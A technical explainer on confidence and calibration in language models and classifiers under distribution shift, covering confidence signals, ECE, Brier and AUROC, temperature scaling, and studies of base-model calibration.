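# How confident language models are on out-of-domain and unfamiliar questions

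## What a model's confidence is and how it is measured

A language model's confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it assigns to its answer being correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers need another way to judge how far to trust an answer. Researchers have several ways to measure confidence, but they have tested them mostly on trivia and exam questions. It is less clear how reliable the measurements are for subjects, periods or types of question that the model's training covered thinly. Classifiers, older systems that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, often stay confident when their inputs change and their accuracy falls. It is harder to tell whether language models fail in the same way, partly because several different quantities can count as a language model's confidence.

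### Four numbers from one question

Take the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and suppose that a model answers "Thomas Jefferson", which is right.

A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If "Thomas" gets a probability of 0.5 and "Jefferson", coming after it, gets 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of 0.49. Products like this shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measure token-probability confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.70. This confidence depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. When Kim and Kang scored the same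 answers from five models, the average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

Token probabilities also depend on wording, so the probability of one meaning can be spread over several strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris". Sampling agreement avoids this problem. The experimenter asks the same question many times, with tokens drawn at random in proportion to their probabilities, then groups the answers by meaning and takes the share in one group as the measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to group the answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) list five example attempts at the question about the third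 president: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Jefferson's share is two in five, or 0.4.

Stated confidence is simpler to obtain. The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, and the model writes, say, "0.95". The model generates these digits like any other tokens, and they need not match the 0.70 or the 0.4.

The remaining signal comes from a trained estimator, which learns from answers marked right or wrong to predict whether the model will be right. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model attempt each of many trivia questions 30 times and marked the attempts. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it on these labels to return about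 two thirds for such a question before the model answered. Other estimators are small classifiers, called probes, that take the model's internal activations as input, or separate models that take the question and the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) counts five families of methods because it lists estimators that use internal states separately from those that use a second model.

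So the same correct answer has received confidences of 0.70, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.8. The figures are invented, apart from the five listed attempts, but this kind of disagreement is common. Some of it is legitimate, because the signals do not all estimate the same thing. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability that a given answer is correct from the probability that the model will answer the question correctly on a new attempt. If the model gives the correct answer, "Thomas Jefferson", in 40% of its attempts and a wrong one in the rest, the ideal value is 1 for the first probability and 0.4 for the second. Kadavath and colleagues' extra output is meant to estimate the second. They also mention an odd case, due to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that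 range at random. It will be right about three times in four, although its answers will hardly ever agree.

### Base models and post-trained models

These numbers also depend on the kind of model that produced them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad stages of training, in which a model first learns the distribution of language in a large body of text and is then refined. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which only predicts the next token. The second produces a post-trained model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation.

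In the second stage, post-training, the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models, for example, first to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to earn rewards for answers that a program can check. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter version through these steps. For the largest OLMo 2 model, *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists about 4.6 trillion training tokens, of which only 1.6 billion, or roughly one in 2,900, came from post-training.

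Post-training is a small part of training, but it matters a good deal for confidence. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each next token a probability that matches how often it occurs in text. Post-training mostly rewards good answers, which a model can give even when its probabilities are badly distorted. Nakkiran and colleagues found that sampling agreement was reliably calibrated only in base models that answered briefly, without reasoning first. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that some of these, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, have no public base version. Findings about base models therefore often can't be checked on the models people use.

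### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence values are overall. A system that skips some questions to lower its error rate depends mainly on discrimination. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself, such as a doctor who reads "90% sure" on a screen.

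Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|$$

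The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers, one compares every such pair and counts a tie as half:

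$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

Low values are good for ECE and Brier. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and four estimators assign confidence to them.

| Answers | Outcome | Rough | Sharp | Inflated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
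| 1 to 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 and 6 | right | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **ECE** | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| **Brier** | | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Rough column has five answers at 0.9, of which four are right, and five at 0.3, of which two are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both groups, so ECE is 0.10. The squared differences between confidence and outcome add up to 2.10 over the ten answers, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 12 and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

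Sharp has the same ECE as Rough but is far more useful, because it separates right answers from wrong ones without a mistake. Its Brier score and AUROC are both better.

In the Inflated column, the confidence of the four wrong answers rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and the rest stays the same. Every right answer still ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC remains 1, but ECE rises to 0.38 because six answers are off by 0.1 and four by 0.8. Average confidence is 0.86 and accuracy is 0.6, an overconfidence of 0.26. ECE would also be 0.26 if a single group from 0.8 to 1 held all ten answers, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. The grouping is a matter of convention. Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. In Kim and Kang's comparison of token-probability and stated confidence, changing how ECE was estimated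 moved the gap between the two by at most 0.027, though it can matter more with only ten answers.

The Constant column shows why ECE should not be reported alone. It gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, which provides no information about any individual answer, yet its ECE is perfect. Xia and colleagues obtained the same result in a simulation with 100,000 questions, and conclude that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that confidences other than the true probabilities can achieve its best value. In the same simulation, an estimator that had access to each question's difficulty but ignored the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. Good scores on a mixture of easy and hard questions may therefore reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

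Constant has a slightly better Brier score than Inflated, even though Inflated sorts the answers well. That ranking is correct for the numbers as they stand. But someone with a few marked answers could fix Inflated by mapping 0.8 to something near 0, and no such mapping would help Constant. The fix works only as long as new questions resemble the marked ones.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated confidence ranked its forecasts about as well as a probe did (AUROC 0.758 versus 0.756) but was less well calibrated (ECE 0.093 versus 0.044). Stated confidence was too high in the upper half of the scale. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%.

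All of these scores depend on the set of questions as well as the model. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the definition of calibration depends on the distribution of questions being averaged over. For example, a model might give a confidence of 0.7 on each of 200 questions, and get 90 of 100 history questions and 50 of 100 tax law questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over the full set, because it gets 140 of the 200 right, but a tax adviser who asks it only the tax law questions would find it overconfident by 0.2.

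### What "out of domain" can mean

A language model trained on much of the public web has no obvious domain boundary, unlike a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal. People who call a question out of domain for a language model may mean quite different things.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts between training and test data by whether they change $p(x)$ (how often each input occurs), $p(y|x)$ (which output is right for a given input), or both. The paper calls a change in only $p(x)$ covariate shift, a change in only $p(y|x)$ label shift, and a change in both full shift. A new subject, such as tax law for a model trained on trivia, is normally a covariate shift, because the questions change but the rule for what counts as a right answer does not.

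Questions from a later period can differ from the training data in more than one way. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Britain?" can change while the wording stays the same, which is a label shift. A question about an election held after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, is a new input.

A new question format can make a model's accuracy and calibration worse even when the facts are familiar. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues took a broad multiple-choice exam and replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got markedly worse, and their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Those models were far weaker than today's, but the distinction between unfamiliar formats and unfamiliar facts still applies.

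A question about a rare entity can look ordinary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Text about birthdays is plentiful, and only this fact was missing or scarce. An invented entity is the extreme case, because the only correct response is to say that it does not exist or that one does not know. If a model answers every such question, its accuracy is 0, its ECE equals its average confidence, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to rank. A study of invented entities therefore has to include real ones to measure discrimination.

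In the last kind of shift, the questions differ from the estimator's training data but may be no less familiar to the language model. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their extra output on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.928 and its Brier score 0.194. After training on several tasks including arithmetic, the figures were 0.987 and 0.042. The arithmetic was equally familiar to the language model in both cases, but the estimator had been trained on it only in the second. The lack of arithmetic training mostly affected the level of confidence and left the ranking largely intact.

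This is one instance of a wider distinction between questions outside the pretraining data and questions outside the data used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. People who fine-tune a model or fit an estimator usually have the examples and can compare them with the test questions. That comparison is harder for pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments on generalisation and found that a sizeable group assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for it. Most of these experiments tested a pretrained model directly, and their share had been growing. *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)* acknowledges that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with such broad pretraining, so it begins with a small model trained from scratch on simple, machine-written children's stories. The experimenters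 give this model words with typos and can be nearly certain that the input is new to it, although the model is too limited for practical use.

Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. None adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests it publishes results on. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early ones as broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists categories such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets. Downloadable models don't help much either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable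 open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for.

A few projects publish their training data, including Olmo, the Swiss model Apertus, and Marin. OLMoTrace lets anyone search the full training data of some OLMo models for passages that match a model's output. Such a search can't settle whether a question is new, because the same content can appear in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items with the same substance as test questions. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates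 on one test and far fewer on the other.

An outsider can only guess how thinly the training data covered a subject like tax law, so a finding that confidence held up out of domain may only mean that the domain was familiar to the model. Questions about events after the training cutoff, or about things the experimenter made up, largely avoid this problem.

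## How classifiers lose calibration when their inputs change

Classifiers are easier to study than language models because experimenters usually know what is in the training data. They can train a network on clean photographs, blur the test photographs by a measured amount, and record how accuracy and confidence change. Accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, and corrections that worked on clean photographs help less on blurred ones.

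### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes one score for each category on its list. A function called softmax turns the $K$ scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers "cat", and its confidence is the highest probability, 0.84.

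Classifiers are trained to lower the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. This training can make them overconfident even on familiar inputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the negative log-likelihood by raising its confidence. In one image network, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the probabilities on test images got worse.

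The loss contains no term for inputs unlike the training examples, so the probabilities there depend on how the network's function happens to extend beyond the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied this in ReLU networks, a very common type built from pieces that are each linear. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters, and stays in, a region where every score is a linear function of the input. The gaps between scores then grow without limit. For example, multiplying the scores above by ten gives 40, 20 and 10, and a confidence about two parts in a billion below 1. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

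The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. It also gives little information about moderate shifts. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes networks whose predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. Researchers therefore need to measure how confident a classifier is on unusual inputs.

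### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular. The engineer leaves the trained network as it is and runs it on a validation set of labelled examples that it did not train on. The next step is to divide all the scores by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\text{confidence}=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

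A search finds the $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the validation set, which the software then uses for every new input. With $T=2$, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "cat" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 would raise it. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the categories, so accuracy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues used this single temperature to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On news articles in 20 categories, the improvement was smaller, from 0.080 to 0.041. But they assumed that the training, validation and test examples all came from the same distribution. A temperature of 2 corrects for the overconfidence seen in the validation set, but it stays at 2 even if new inputs make the network more overconfident. In Hein and colleagues' setting,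 temperature scaling only delays the problem, since scores of 40, 20 and 10 still give a confidence of 0.99995 after division by 2.

### Corrupted images and unfamiliar newsgroups

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of such methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also trained a classifier to predict clicks on online advertisements and tested it while replacing a growing share of its input values with random ones.

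Besides temperature scaling, they tested dropout and ensembles. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages over many runs. Their ensembles averaged the probabilities of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The table gives ECE at three points in the range of shifted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Data | Point in the range | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
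|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed about 60% of the calibration error at the lower quartile and the median, but under 40% at the upper quartile. On the advertisements, it made calibration slightly worse. Ensembles did best on the badly distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. That advantage is less clear on the advertisements, where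 ensembles had the best Brier scores at most levels of shift but not the lowest ECE.

The text experiment is closer to a language model's situation. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, which it did with 95.5% accuracy, and then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups. None of its categories was right for these posts, so ideally it would spread its probability widely. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts, and temperature scaling made little difference.

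*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) closely reproduced the earlier figures for single networks, dropout and ensembles in a rerun on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different network and shorter training.

### Text classifiers that start from a pretrained model

The newsgroup network learned from a few thousand posts. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 with 110 million parameters in the versions tested, had first learned from large amounts of general text. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both on three classification tasks and tested each on a second data set for the same task. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then the more varied MNLI), whether two texts mean the same (questions from Quora, then tweets), and which of four endings suits a description (SWAG, then HellaSWAG, which its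 makers designed to be hard for such models). These are RoBERTa's results, with temperatures fitted on the original data set only:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original) | 0.91 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| MNLI (new) | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Quora (original) | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Twitter (new) | 0.87 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| SWAG (original) | 0.82 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
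| HellaSWAG (new) | 0.42 | 0.119 | 0.112 |

Calibration always got worse, but not in proportion to the drop in accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 12 points and expected calibration error (ECE) stayed low, while on Twitter, accuracy fell by only 4 points and ECE quadrupled. HellaSWAG looks like the worst case, although RoBERTa's confidence did fall on it. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's must have dropped from at least 0.80 on SWAG to at most 0.54 on HellaSWAG. A simpler network without RoBERTa's pretraining had an ECE of 0.40 on HellaSWAG.

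Temperature scaling removed more than half of the error on MNLI but almost none on HellaSWAG, where the correction fitted on SWAG was far too weak. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett did better on HellaSWAG with label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct category instead of 1. ECE fell to 0.021 on HellaSWAG but rose to 0.088 on SWAG, because label smoothing made the model less confident in general, which only helps where the model is often wrong.

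### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and regions. Classifiers fine-tuned from broadly pretrained models were better calibrated after the shift than classifiers trained from scratch, and ensembles of three models improved calibration for both kinds. The best remedy for single models was to fit the temperature on the validation images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. As with label smoothing, this often made calibration worse on the original data.

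Pretrained models still lose calibration under severe shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) to label satellite and aerial images. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, nearly always because of overconfidence. The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud.

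Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for this. Lehmann and colleagues combined five simple classifiers that shared one encoder, so all five received the same misleading numbers and probably made the same mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 ensembles consisted of ten complete networks, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

A correction fitted on the old data can also push confidence in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays and applied to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence. ECE changed little and inconsistently, but confidence in wrong diagnoses rose in all four settings. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) evaluates a variant of temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.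 The variant beats ordinary temperature scaling at every strength of corruption, but its error also grows steadily as the corruption gets stronger.

Changes in the inputs can affect discrimination and calibration differently. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of medical image encoders, found cases in which the scores still separated diseases well on corrupted images although the probabilities had become unreliable. Across 43 combinations of encoder and data set, loss of discrimination and loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63. The paper's AUROC measures how well scores separate the categories, which is related to, but different from, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested how well confidence does this by letting the classifiers skip their least confident predictions. Under heavy cloud, skipping them did not eliminate the errors, because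 many wrong predictions had high confidence.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) noticed that networks are often best calibrated early in training. While they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% and ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities and from how the copy groups examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the method gave lower ECE than most rival methods at every level of corruption.

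The language model they tested was Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on three other sets of multiple-choice questions. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option's letter, so the language model works as a classifier with a few categories. The table shows accuracy for standard fine-tuning, and the other two methods came within four points of it.

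| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, standard | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, early copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (original) | 0.93 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.125 |

If the standard model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average confidence was about 0.99 on ARC-Easy and still about 0.97 on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 21 points lower. Label smoothing cut the calibration error by two fifths on ARC-Easy but did not reduce it on ARC-Challenge.

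The standard model was overconfident on the hard questions in ARC-Challenge whether or not it had trained on similar ones. Its ECE on that set was 0.183 after Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy, and 0.172 after they fine-tuned it on ARC-Challenge itself. The shift mattered more for the new method, whose ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.093 after training on ARC-Easy and 0.036 after training on ARC-Challenge.

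### Three tests for language models

The experiments on classifiers suggest three questions to ask of each confidence signal in a language model.

When inputs change, a classifier's accuracy typically falls faster than its confidence. Comparing overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) before and after the shift shows whether this has happened. If accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and average confidence from 0.92 to 0.85, overconfidence has grown from 0.02 to 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone isn't enough to show this, because it also rises when a model becomes underconfident.

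Comparing AUROC on the old and new questions shows whether discrimination has fallen along with calibration. If it hasn't, a few graded answers from the new domain may be enough to correct the confidence values.

A correction fitted before the shift, whether a temperature, a trained estimator or a change to the training itself, may no longer work after it. The fair test compares the corrected and uncorrected models on the same new questions. Comparing the corrected model's ECE on old and new questions would mix the failure of the correction with the difficulty of the questions, as the ARC-Challenge figures show.

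## Token probabilities: why next-word training calibrates a model, and where that stops

Base models and classifiers train on the same kind of loss, the negative log-likelihood, but base models predict the next token instead of a category. Classifiers often end up overconfident, yet base models tend to be well calibrated on ordinary questions. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple offer an explanation that also shows how little this training guarantees on subjects the training data rarely covered.

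### How overconfidence raises the loss

Suppose that on some questions a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning. For the capital of France, that would be the combined probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other string with the same meaning. If the favoured meaning is right on only 60% of these questions, the model could lower its loss with a simple change. Whenever its confidence is 0.7, it multiplies the probability of every string with the favoured meaning by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3. Its confidence is then 0.6, and its average loss on these questions falls by

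$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss. If a model assigned 70% probability to tokens that were correct only 60% of the time, lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the loss. Pretraining should already have made such a simple change, so the gap should not exist.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on question $x$, meaning the total probability of its favoured meaning. A reweighting rule $\tau$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and changes the probability of each answer string $z$ to

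$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c(x))\cdot\mathbf{1}[z\text{ has the favoured meaning}]\bigr)$$

In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal on a distribution of questions and answers if no such rule lowers its average loss there. According to the theorem, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a distribution exactly when the model is locally loss-optimal there.

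To see why, let $y$ be 1 if the favoured meaning is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small $\tau$ changes the average loss by about the average of $\tau(c)\,(c-y)$. If accuracy at some level of confidence is above $c$, a small $\tau$ that is positive at that level and zero elsewhere lowers the loss. If accuracy is below $c$, a negative $\tau$ there does the same. If accuracy equals $c$ at every level, the average is zero for every rule, and larger changes don't help either because the loss is convex in $\tau$.

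The theorem does not show that pretraining reaches this optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does by making every improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and four other co-authors had proved only a weaker form of this assumption in 2024. The reweighting must also be easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it has to start by adjusting the probabilities for its first token. It can only do this if it can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

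This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, because the model can't predict where the reasoning will lead. It may also fail after training with a different kind of loss.

### Why rare subjects get little correction

The theorem applies to one distribution at a time, so calibration on the pretraining text as a whole does not guarantee calibration on each subject within it. To predict calibration on a particular test, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the model is locally loss-optimal on that test's questions alone. They consider this plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, so their prediction covers only in-distribution data. They would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, for example, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

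To be calibrated on several subjects at once, a model must also recognise which subject a question belongs to, so that it can lower its confidence on one and raise it on another. The tests that Nakkiran and colleagues use are easy to tell apart. Familiar and unfamiliar facts may not be, since a question about an obscure footballer looks much like one about a famous footballer.

Even if the model can recognise a rare subject, correcting its confidence there barely lowers its average loss. Suppose questions like those in the example make up one in a million of the questions in the training text. Correcting them lowers the loss by 0.023 on each but by only 0.000000023 on average, and a network of limited size can probably lower it more by improving elsewhere. There may also be too few examples to reveal the error. With ten examples of a subject, it is nearly impossible to tell an accuracy of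 60% from one of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it follows from their argument.

More training data probably helps only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) analyses a related fault, in which a model's text becomes more random the longer it writes. In the paper's simplified account, the model derails after producing a token it saw only once in training. Language has a few very common items and many rare ones, so a larger data set always brings in new rare items, and their share of the text shrinks slowly. The same is presumably true of facts about obscure people and places.

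### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's GPT models). Each prompt contained five examples and called for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share with the most common meaning, which estimates the total probability the model gives that meaning. They counted the model as correct if that meaning was right.

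In more than 650 such evaluations, only base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. The SimpleQA results are the most relevant to unfamiliar questions. A calibrated model must have low confidence on questions it mostly gets wrong, so these base models were unsure about many obscure facts, which is better than the argument about rare subjects implies. But SimpleQA questions look like ordinary trivia, which is common on the web, and this may have helped.

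Reasoning before answering made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, as predicted. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers to a question was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others, so the models were underconfident. The same models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they answered without reasoning first.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well and high where it predicted badly, which happened mainly when the model reasoned before answering. This fits the theory, although the evidence comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one set of questions.

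Many classifiers trained on a similar loss still end up overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, as happened with the image network of Guo and colleagues. Stopping early removes one cause of overconfidence on familiar inputs, but it doesn't protect language models on unfamiliar ones, because the held-out text normally comes from the same mixture as the training text.

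### Changes of question format

The argument also depends on the prompt resembling something in the pretraining data. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a format that worked very well for base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers with letters and read off the probability of each letter, so every answer was a single token and alternative wordings no longer mattered. The largest model was well calibrated on a broad collection of tasks, including logic problems that were difficult for it. It was even well calibrated on TruthfulQA, where the theory does not guarantee calibration. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included examples.

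Replacing the last option with "none of the above" undid much of this calibration, and putting five or twenty examples in the prompt did not fix it. When Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the 52-billion-parameter model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether the answer was true or false, the model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1. Because the model could judge answers separately, the difficulty seems to lie with the "none of the above" option itself.

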